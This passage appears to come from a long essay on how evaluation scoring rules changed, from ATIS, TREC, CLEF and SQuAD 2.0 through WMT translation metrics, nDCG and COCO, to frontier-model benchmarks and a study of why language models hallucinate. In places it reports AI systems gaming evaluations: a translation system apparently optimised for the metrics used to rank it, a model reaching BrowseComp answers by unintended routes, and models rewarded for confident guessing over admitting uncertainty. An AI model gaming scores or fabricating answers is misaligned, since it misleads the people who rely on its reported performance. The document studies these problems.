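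The two tests differed in other ways. The database had grown from 11 cities to 46. A larger share of the questions depended on context, and these seem to have been harder than before. The lowest error rate on them rose from 6.4 to 13.8 percent, even with wrong answers and abstentions counted equally in both years. A harder test could explain why wrong answers became more common. BBN's system got 85 percent right both times, while its wrong answers rose from 7 to 15 percent. But a harder test should have made cautious systems abstain more, and they abstained less. This confound therefore makes the rule's effect on abstention look smaller than it was.

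No comparison group kept the old rule, and only seven sites took part. The closest substitute is the sites without ARPA contracts, which NIST called volunteers. Pallett and colleagues observed that some sites, typically these volunteers, still used "No Answer" more than the others, a strategy that would have helped under the old penalty. Perhaps the volunteers had less time to retune their systems. Unisys's system left 172 of 773 questions unanswered, although even poor guesses could only have helped its score.

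A bug in SRI's 1993 entry shows how much one such change affected scores. The bug replaced some answers with "No Answer". When SRI fixed it and resubmitted, non-answers fell from 62 to 15, and the system gained 28 right answers and 19 wrong ones. The fix lowered the error rate by 3.7 points under the new rule, from 21.9 to 18.2 percent, but would have lowered it by only 1.2 points under the old one.

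The rule change probably caused the contractors to give up their remaining abstentions. Its effect on the number of wrong answers is much less certain.

### TREC's confidence-weighted score

TREC's question-answering track tried another approach in 2002. Ellen Voorhees, who coordinated the track, had each system give one answer to each of 500 questions and list the questions in order of confidence. The confidence-weighted score was

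$$\text{CWS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\text{number right among the first } i}{i}$$

where Q is the number of questions. This adapts average precision, with confidence in an answer taking the place of a document's rank. Suppose a system answers three questions and gets two right. If it puts the wrong answer last, it scores (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.89. If it puts the wrong answer first, it scores (0 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.39. Accuracy is two thirds in both cases.

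With 500 questions, a wrong answer in first place loses about 3,400 times as many points as one in last place. But a guess in last place never scores lower than a blank there. The measure therefore rewarded systems for identifying doubtful answers but gave them no reason to leave those answers blank.

Groups responded by estimating confidence, with mixed success. The Russian company InsightSoft's system came second with 271 right answers and a score of 0.69. The National University of Singapore's system had 290 right answers but came third with 0.61. It would have scored about 0.58 with its answers in random order, so its confidence estimates raised its score very little.

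The track dropped the measure from its main task the following year. That task now combined short factual questions with requests for lists and definitions, and the track scored the factual questions by plain accuracy. It may have dropped the measure partly because a single confidence ranking would have been awkward to apply across all three types. The European campaign CLEF and the first PASCAL challenge on textual entailment, in which systems judged whether one sentence follows from another, both reported the measure alongside accuracy, but neither replaced accuracy with it.

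### CLEF's c@1

CLEF later introduced a measure that gave credit for leaving questions blank. Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo set out the reasoning in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011), after CLEF had used the measure in its 2009 task on European legislation. With n questions, of which a system gets n_R right and leaves n_U unanswered,

$$c@1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(n_R + n_U\frac{n_R}{n}\right)$$

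Each unanswered question earns credit equal to the system's overall accuracy, as if the system would have got that share of the unanswered questions right. A system that leaves everything blank has an accuracy of zero and so scores zero, which avoids the INRS problem.

Two Romanian systems from the 2009 task show the effect, one from the Romanian Academy's institute for artificial intelligence and the other from the university in Iași.

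| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Iași | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The Academy's system scores 237/500 + (107/500)(237/500) = 0.474 + 0.101 = 0.575. The two systems are equal by accuracy, although Iași's gave 108 more wrong answers.

The incentive is gentler than a fixed penalty. If a system answers one more question with probability p of being right, its average c@1 rises when

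$$p > \frac{n_R}{n+n_U-1}$$

For the Academy's system, the right-hand side is 237/606, or 39 percent. A system that answers everything should start leaving blanks only where its confidence is roughly below its accuracy. The scoring therefore encourages a poor system to guess on nearly everything, which is perhaps the opposite of what a user would want. The F-measure has a similar weakness.

Teams responded to the measure differently. The Academy's second entry left 156 questions blank and scored 0.68, while both of Iași's entries answered every question. CLEF kept c@1 for later reading-comprehension tasks. PAN, a series of shared tasks on authorship, also adopted it for systems that decide whether the same person wrote two texts and can decline hard cases. The measure remained uncommon outside these related campaigns. Neither ignorance of the alternative nor technical difficulty fully explains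 this, because its developers had made a clear written case for it and organisers had shown that it worked.

### SQuAD 2.0 makes abstention a right answer

Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). Their earlier dataset, SQuAD, asked systems to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Every question had an answer there, so a system could just pick the likeliest phrase. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that looked similar but had no answer in the paragraph. A strong system that had scored 86 percent on SQuAD scored 66 percent on SQuAD 2.0.

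The new questions are much like ATIS's Class X, except that they count toward the score. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full credit and any answer earns none. On an answerable one, abstaining earns nothing, the same as a completely wrong answer. One of the two official metrics gives partial credit for overlap with the reference, and the other requires an exact match. Suppose a system assigns a 40 percent probability to its best phrase, 25 percent to all other phrases combined, and 35 percent to there being no answer. Under exact match, answering gives it a higher expected score than abstaining, although its answer will probably be wrong.

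SQuAD 2.0 rewards a system for detecting that a question has no answer, but not for abstaining when it can't find an answer that exists. A system that is certain the paragraph contains the answer should therefore always guess, even if it can't find it.

Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, compared the score of its best phrase with a score for "no answer". Google chose the threshold that worked best on practice data, much as SRI had done in 1992. Within about a year, the best systems had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0. Unlike the other measures here, SQuAD 2.0 became a standard benchmark, and developers reported it for new language models until scores were too high to distinguish them.

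It had several advantages unrelated to abstention, including a popular predecessor, free data and a public leaderboard. Users could also keep the metrics and software they knew, because it changed the questions and not the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Negative marking in exams

Examiners have faced the same choice for much longer. On a multiple-choice test with k options, the traditional correction for guessing is

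$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. The SAT, an American university admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess then gained nothing on average, and the break-even confidence was 20 percent. This happens to be the same penalty as Hirschman and colleagues' estimate for ATIS, although it came from the number of options and not from any harm that an error caused.

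The College Board removed the SAT's deduction for wrong answers in March 2016, after doing the same for its Advanced Placement exams in 2011. It described the new scoring as simpler and said the change would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The ACT, the SAT's main competitor, had no deduction either.

There was also a fairness argument against the old rule, because scores reflected willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. A student who could rule out one of five options had at least a 25 percent chance of being right and should have guessed, but cautious students often didn't. Katherine Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, found in an experiment that women skipped more questions than men when wrong answers carried a penalty, which lowered their scores relative to men with the same knowledge. With no penalty, nearly everyone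 answered every question.

That objection is weaker for machines, since developers can set a threshold without the pressure of an exam, but a simpler rule is still appealing.

Some other exams still use negative marking. NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools, gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. Each question has four options, so a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average.

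### What the cases have in common

The rules differ a good deal in how confident a system or student has to be before answering pays:

| Rule | Break-even confidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS, 1990 to 1992 | 50% | The funder's program manager dropped it |
| Confidence-weighted score | 0% | Lasted one year in TREC's main task |
| c@1 | Up to about the system's own accuracy | Stayed mostly within CLEF and PAN |
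| SQuAD 2.0 | The chance that no answer exists | Became a standard benchmark |
| SAT before 2016 | 20% | The exam's owner dropped it |

In every case a single organiser or committee set the rule, so nobody had to wait for other groups to switch. Participants who adjusted often did so within a round or two, mostly by moving a threshold. More rarely, they added a component to help the system detect its mistakes, as CMU did with its extra module.

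None of the penalties was based on a measurement of how much harm wrong answers do. When researchers did measure this for ATIS, they got a much lower figure than the committee had assumed, and the figure varied with the interface. Any particular penalty was therefore easy to question. Counting only right answers also sets a penalty, of zero, but few people see that as a decision that needs defending.

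These cases are weak evidence for lock-in in the strict sense. The ATIS penalty and the SAT deduction ended because the people in charge changed their minds, and there is no sign that either group privately preferred the old rule but went along with what others were doing. The limited spread of c@1 fits lock-in better, but it could also be explained by researchers not caring much about abstention. SQuAD 2.0 spread furthest, but it didn't change the reward for guessing on answerable questions. Current proposals to penalise errors would require a bigger change than SQuAD 2.0 did.

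## Before and after: metrics that were replaced

Penalties for wrong answers mostly fell out of use or stayed within one evaluation campaign, but some other changes to scoring rules have lasted. Translation evaluators changed both how people judge translations and which formulas they use in place of human judges. Search researchers largely moved from average precision to a measure that distinguishes good documents from excellent ones. In object detection, where a program draws boxes around the objects in a photograph, a new dataset came with a stricter scoring rule.

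### How WMT changed its human judging

WMT has long based its official ranking on human judgement. According to a table in WMT's overview slides, judges ranked sentences in ten of its first eleven campaigns. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes how a judge saw a source sentence, a reference and up to five systems' translations, and put the translations in order. Ranking five translations gave ten comparisons between pairs of systems. The contestants did the judging, and the organisers asked each team for 100 batches per system. A batch took just over five minutes on average, so entering one system meant nearly nine hours of judging.

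A ranking shows that one system is better than another, but not whether either is good. The 2016 organisers therefore ran a second method alongside it, direct assessment, in which a judge compares one translation with the reference and rates it from 0 to 100. Judges need to know only the target language, so crowd workers can do it. WMT (2016) reported that the two methods correlated highly. There were enough crowd workers for every language pair into English, but for only one pair out of English, English to Russian. Direct assessment became the official method the next year.

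In 2021 the organisers of WMT's metrics contest stopped relying on the main task's human ratings and collected their own. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) explains that direct assessment had rated human translations below machine ones, while experts rated them higher. In 2022, 63 percent of the crowd's ratings failed quality checks.

The experts used a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error and its severity, and the score is a weighted sum. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. A sentence with a mistranslated name, a clumsy phrase and a missing comma would typically score 6.1, where zero is perfect.

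WMT's main translation task settled on error span annotation, a cheaper compromise. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) used it for human evaluation. Judges mark errors as major or minor, without assigning detailed categories, then score the translation from 0 to 100. In 2025 WMT used this method for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

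One argument for the experts made sense for the systems of 2022 but not for those of 2025. Freitag and colleagues wrote that failing to rank human translations first is "usually a signal for a corrupt human evaluation". Yet Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Either the best systems had caught up with the translators WMT hires, or the judges preferred the machines' style.

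The latest change partly restores the first method. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), judges marked errors in several translations side by side but still gave each one its own score out of 100. With three translations on the screen, they needed 53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8, and two judges' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points instead of 20. WMT planned to use a contrastive method in 2026, and *Hy-MT3* cites that year's findings with the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

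### How a learned metric works

Human ratings also supply the training data for the metrics that have partly replaced BLEU. The best known is COMET, which the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020. Its developers train it in five steps:

1. They collect examples from past WMT rounds, each with a source sentence, a system's translation, a reference and a human rating.
2. They put the ratings on a common scale by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. An 85 from someone who averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10, becomes 1.5. So does an 80 from a harsher rater with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.
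3. A multilingual language model converts each of the three texts into a list of numbers.
4. A small network combines the lists into one predicted rating.
5. A training program compares the prediction M with the human rating h and adjusts the model to reduce the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i-h_i)^2$$

A researcher scores a new system by averaging the predictions over a test set. No word has to match the reference, so "declined to sign" can score as well as "did not sign".

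Human ratings of translations are noisy. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) reports correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators, even on WMT's expert data. Tan and Monz therefore trained a metric on pairs of translations, rather than on individual ratings, to learn which one people preferred. The metric was built on the same language model as COMET and put 85.8 percent of system pairs from 2022 in the right order, compared with 82.8 percent for COMET.

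### "Stop Using BLEU"

In a 2022 report whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", Freitag and colleagues averaged each metric's rank over 201 comparisons that varied the language, the kind of text and the test formula. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation. That year was also the first since 2008 in which nobody entered a new metric based purely on matching words or characters.

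The winner, MetricX, came from Google, and the runner-up was a new version of COMET. Google and Unbabel had also paid for the expert ratings, and their employees were among the report's authors. That is an obvious conflict of interest. Fortunately, the report also tests the metrics against ratings from the main translation task, where most judges outside the into-English pairs were professionals. The table gives the share of system pairs that each metric ranked as people did:

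| | Mostly professional raters | Crowd workers comparing with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | 86.2% | 62.0% |
| COMET-22 | 84.2% | 62.6% |
| chrF | 76.2% | 66.6% |
| BLEU | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The professionals' ratings support the report's conclusion, but BLEU beats both learned metrics when the crowd's ratings are the standard. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers rushed by comparing surface wording with the reference, as BLEU does. This is plausible, but the languages may also have mattered, because the crowd judged only translations into English and the professionals judged the other directions. The case for replacing BLEU therefore depended a good deal on first rejecting the crowd's ratings in favor of the professionals'.

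The metrics' rankings also depended on the test formula. In 2021, simple pairwise accuracy placed chrF in the top group but not COMET. The organisers kept that formula in 2022 but gave it a quarter of the weight because it had separated the metrics poorly.

It is hard to say how quickly authors followed the report's advice, because the best count of BLEU's use in papers ends in 2020.

### Systems trained on the new metrics

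Learned metrics can also disagree with human judges. In 2025 WMT had too many systems to judge by hand, so the organisers used a blend of automatic scorers to choose about 18 for each language pair for human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by the blend in every pair but one, but human judges rated it less highly. In the table, an automatic rank of 1 is best, and human scores are out of 100.

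| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |

Kocmi and colleagues think this may be because the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it to score well on a metric related to COMET and on a language model acting as judge. The blend contained metrics closely related to both. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, and the best of the smaller open models for ten language pairs.

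Its biggest fall from first place, in Egyptian Arabic, probably had another cause. It ranked first by the blend but scored 3.2 with human judges, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the dialect, a mistake that scorers can easily miss if they don't check the output's language.

WMT responded by relying less on automatic scores. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system, and WMT (2026) said it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would also lack the reference translations needed to calculate BLEU.

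The old metrics are still used, however. In 2025 the organisers chose systems for Bhojpuri and Maasai using only chrF++, a variant of chrF, because nobody had established that learned metrics work for those languages. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) trained models to combine several metrics and found that BLEU contributed most on very short texts. They also found that the 2022 version of COMET was about equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro on single segments, although it is now much worse than general language models at ranking systems.

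Newer metrics also leave open the older question of how one score can reflect both adequacy and fluency. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found that the system with better adequacy had worse fluency in 26 to 33 percent of pairs in WMT's expert data. No single score can match both rankings in those cases.

### Discounted cumulative gain in retrieval

Average precision has only two kinds of document, relevant and not relevant. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed a measure that gives more credit for better documents and less for documents further down the list. In its common form,

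$$\text{DCG}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where g is the document's grade, i its rank and k the number of results that count. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that only four documents exist, with grades from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent):

| Rank | Divisor | Grade in the system's order | Credit | Grade in the best order | Credit |
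|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 2 | 0.861 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.361 | | 4.762 |

The system's nDCG is 3.361/4.762 = 0.71. If the system swapped its first and third documents, so that the excellent one came first, nDCG would rise to 0.92. Average precision would be 0.81 for both rankings, if every grade above 0 counts as relevant.

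The new measure suited web search. Few people look past the first page of results, and nobody can count all the relevant pages on the web, as average precision requires. Search companies could instead pay raters to grade the top results. In *Learning to Rank Using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) used nDCG at Microsoft to evaluate a neural network that ranked web pages. They replaced the grade g with 2 to the power of g, minus 1, which makes an excellent page worth seven times as much as a marginal one. The name nDCG, like BLEU, therefore covers several formulas, and the example scores 0.62 with this version and 0.69 with Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original discount.

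Academic researchers were slow to switch from average precision, which was still their primary measure in 2008. When TREC's Deep Learning track began in 2019, its organisers had documents graded on a four-point scale and made nDCG over the first ten results the main measure, but still listed average precision in their tables. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) used the same measure for *BEIR*, a collection of retrieval datasets that became a standard test. Most of those datasets have only yes-or-no judgements, so nDCG's original advantage, handling graded judgements, is irrelevant to them, but one measure could serve the whole collection.

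### Object detection from PASCAL VOC to COCO

An object detector returns boxes with labels and confidence scores. To decide whether a box is right, a scorer compares it with one that a person drew, using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

The PASCAL VOC challenge, which ran from 2005 to 2012, counted a detector's box as correct if its intersection over union with a human-drawn box (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) exceeded 0.5. The organisers set the threshold low on purpose because human-drawn boxes are imprecise. They ranked a detector's boxes by confidence and calculated average precision for each type of object.

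Until 2009 the challenge used the eleven-point version of average precision that TREC had started with. The scorer took the best precision at or beyond each recall level from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, and averaged the eleven values. This method distinguished poorly between weak detectors. With no false alarms, a detector that found 1 percent of the objects scored 1/11, or 9.1 percent, the same as one that found 9 percent of them.

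In 2010 the organisers switched to the full area under the precision–recall curve, which gives those detectors 1 and 9 percent. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge: A Retrospective* (2015) that the old calculation could not distinguish between methods with low scores. The new rule applied to every entrant at once, but researchers kept using the old one with the 2007 images, the last set with public test answers. Popular software chose the formula by the year of the data.

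A larger change came with COCO, a dataset that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Microsoft COCO*. Its scoring software, which was in use by the first detection challenge in 2015, averages the result over ten overlap thresholds:

$$\text{AP}_{\text{COCO}}=\frac{1}{10}\left(\text{AP}_{0.50}+\text{AP}_{0.55}+\dots+\text{AP}_{0.95}\right)$$

Suppose a detector finds every object but draws each box a fifth of its width too far to the right. The IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, so the boxes pass at four of COCO's ten thresholds. The detector scores 100 percent under VOC's rule and 40 percent under COCO's.

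COCO's software also printed the score at the 0.5 threshold, so authors could report both scores without extra work. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) reported 35.9 percent at the 0.5 threshold and 19.7 percent under COCO's new rule.

Redmon and Farhadi (2018) objected to the change in *YOLOv3*, asking "Why did we switch metrics anyway?" and pointing out that the original COCO paper had put off its discussion of metrics. They cited evidence that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. The 0.5 threshold favored their own detector, which narrowly beat a version of RetinaNet there, by 57.9 to 57.5, but lost by 33.0 to 37.8 on COCO's average. A program that counts cars may not need boxes as accurate as those a robot needs to grasp objects. COCO's average became the usual headline score anyway, with the 0.5 score still reported in a second column.

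### New data, organisers and double reporting

| | WMT's human judging | BLEU to learned metrics | Average precision to nDCG | VOC's rule to COCO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | WMT's organisers | Mostly individual authors | Search companies, track organisers and authors | The dataset's creators |
| What forced the issue | Rankings gave no absolute score; crowd ratings then proved unreliable | Disagreement with expert judges | Web search and graded judgements | Loose boxes earned full credit |
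| Both reported | Yes, in 2016 | Sometimes | Often | Yes, by the same software |
| Time taken | A year for the first switch | Unfinished in 2025, five years after COMET | More than 15 years | A few years |
| What remained | Side-by-side comparison | BLEU and chrF as secondary or fallback metrics | Average precision in results tables | The score at 0.5 |

In object detection, a new dataset seems to have helped most in replacing the old metric. COCO had no earlier results that a new scoring rule could make incomparable, and anyone who wanted to use its leaderboard had to accept its scoring. On the VOC 2007 images, by contrast, researchers kept using the old formula even after the challenge changed it. But new data isn't enough on its own, since WMT released a new test set every year and researchers kept scoring translations with BLEU.

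Central organisers changed metrics fastest. WMT replaced sentence ranking within a year of trialling the new method, and VOC changed how it calculated its metric between one challenge and the next. But these organisers could set the metrics only for their own events, as was also true of the organisers of the Message Understanding Conferences.

Reporting the old and new metrics together made the changes less risky, and it let WMT check that direct assessment gave similar rankings before relying on it. But double reporting doesn't seem to cause a switch by itself. From 2018, translation researchers could calculate chrF and BLEU with the same program, yet many still reported only BLEU.

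In 2009, researchers at Yahoo and elsewhere proposed expected reciprocal rank, a retrieval metric that models a user who stops reading once a document satisfies them. Yahoo used it to pick the winners of a 2010 public contest, which had a new dataset and also reported nDCG. TREC's web track made it a primary measure too. Most researchers still settled on nDCG, perhaps because it was already familiar and the two metrics often gave similar rankings.

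That failure is unusually easy to find because a large company and TREC backed the measure. Most failed proposals leave only a rarely cited paper, so comparing only successful changes tends to make change look easier than it is.

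## How frontier models are scored now, and experiments with other rules

Developers of frontier models replace their tests far more often than speech or translation researchers did, but they have mostly kept one scoring rule. In late 2026, the headline number is usually a success rate, such as the share of questions answered correctly, software patches that pass or tasks completed. Some developers also report wrong answers and abstentions, usually well away from the headline number.

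### What developers announce

OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra opens with scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A penalty for errors would barely change scores this high. A model that solves 98 percent of the problems can get at most 2 percent wrong, so subtracting its errors from its correct answers would still leave at least 96 percent. A penalty matters more on tests that models still often fail and on questions nobody can answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy on real-world questions will never reach 100 percent because some of them are unanswerable.

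Google has also emphasized accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, its 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 used accuracy as the overall result for SimpleQA.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens instead with what the model did before release, such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, notes that Anthropic's first post about the model gave only its speed and price, and that a table of fourteen benchmarks followed half a minute later. These feats are far more impressive than the translations that ALPAC distrusted in 1966, but a list of successes likewise gives no failure rate.

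Cost and time have also begun to appear beside scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Astra was better on both measures, but a higher score often takes more time or money. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 69.2 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while a version of GPT-5.2 scored 72.9 percent at roughly 11 times the cost per task.

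The rule for combining the parts of a task can change a score much more than any of this. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 gives 92.0 percent as the average share of criteria met, but 16.91 percent as the share of tasks that met every criterion. Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of that size. If a model meets each criterion with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it meets all 21 criteria of a task with probability

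$$0.92^{21} \approx 0.17$$

Raising 0.92 to 0.96 would lift the second figure from 17 to 42 percent, so a developer can describe the same improvement as a gain of 4 or 25 percentage points. The strict rule suits a law firm that would have to redo any flawed document, and the lenient one suits a lawyer who plans to edit the draft anyway.

Safety refusals have created a new kind of non-answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how that model's safeguards, which block some biology and cybersecurity requests, complicated its evaluation. Through the interface that most evaluators used, a blocked question came back with no answer. Evaluators could count it as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and include that model's answer in Fable 5's score. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others tested what a customer would get. Both approaches are defensible,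 but their scores appear under the same model name even though they measure different things.

Correcting a score also requires choosing a scoring rule. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, because the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. For the single-agent result, it marked three such answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For the multi-agent result, it removed the leaks and reran eleven questions. The model answered eight of them correctly again, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

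### Composite indices

Long results tables lead many readers to a single index, and an index can hide opposite rankings. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the index of the research group Epoch AI:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

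A programmer who chose by the overall figure would pick the model that is weaker at programming.

The scores also change over time. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, so new results can shift a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. This may explain the extra two points.

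Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index more abruptly, and changing what went into the index erased a five-point lead. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) complained that other comparisons were using an outdated version of an index to announce a 66 to 61 win for Anthropic's model. Both models scored 53 on the current version. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports the same tie and identifies the index as Artificial Analysis's.

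### The Nature study

Most of these figures still give a wrong answer the same credit as "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues made the fullest case against this in a 2026 *Nature* paper, which developed their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang wrote the preprint while at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech.

Their paper begins with why models make things up at all. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that it will then produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. They imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model to sort it by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. Each particular error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|)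 in the list. If the sorter accepts it, the model generates it at least twice as often as that. Adding up the cases gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the model's error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones, V is the set of valid statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that this kind of training tends to keep small. The middle term is often small too. For example, a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

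A model that can't distinguish true from false statements of a given kind will generate false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. Capitals of countries appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the effect.

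Later training could still teach a model to abstain, and several methods reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to adopt these methods, because the tests they care about penalize abstention.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten evaluations that featured on four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no meaningful credit for admitting uncertainty. These included multiple-choice tests with no "I don't know" option, mathematics problems graded against a known answer, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or fabrications gets 5 or 6, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

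Ten evaluations are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them. HELM, one of the projects they drew on, also runs tests that reward abstention. One is a bias test that asks questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, when nothing in the question points to either and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But they looked at the leaderboard HELM displayed first, which is fair if the aim is to measure what developers compete on.

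Most of the ten benchmarks are no longer headline results. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has entries for Humanity's Last Exam and newer versions of SWE-bench, but none for the other eight. Their replacements are mostly harder tasks, and many are still scored by the share of successes. Exceptions include HealthBench, a medical test whose graders can deduct points for harmful statements.

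### The experiment with open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer would want to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. In February 2026, they ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this method, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

The experiment used two kinds of prompt. A closed rubric gave only the question, and an open rubric added the scoring rule after it. The open rubric rewarded abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A penalty of L for errors corresponds to a reward of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining, which is also the break-even confidence. A penalty of 3 thus becomes 75 percent credit for abstaining.

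The table gives average scores with no penalty, which is accuracy, and with a penalty of 1, which is net score.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
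| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47 to 15 percent for Grok 4, which most users would consider a large improvement. But accuracy also fell, by 10 and 13 points respectively, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it.

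When the rule was stated, the check helped all four models in both columns. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9, where every model scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering nothing.

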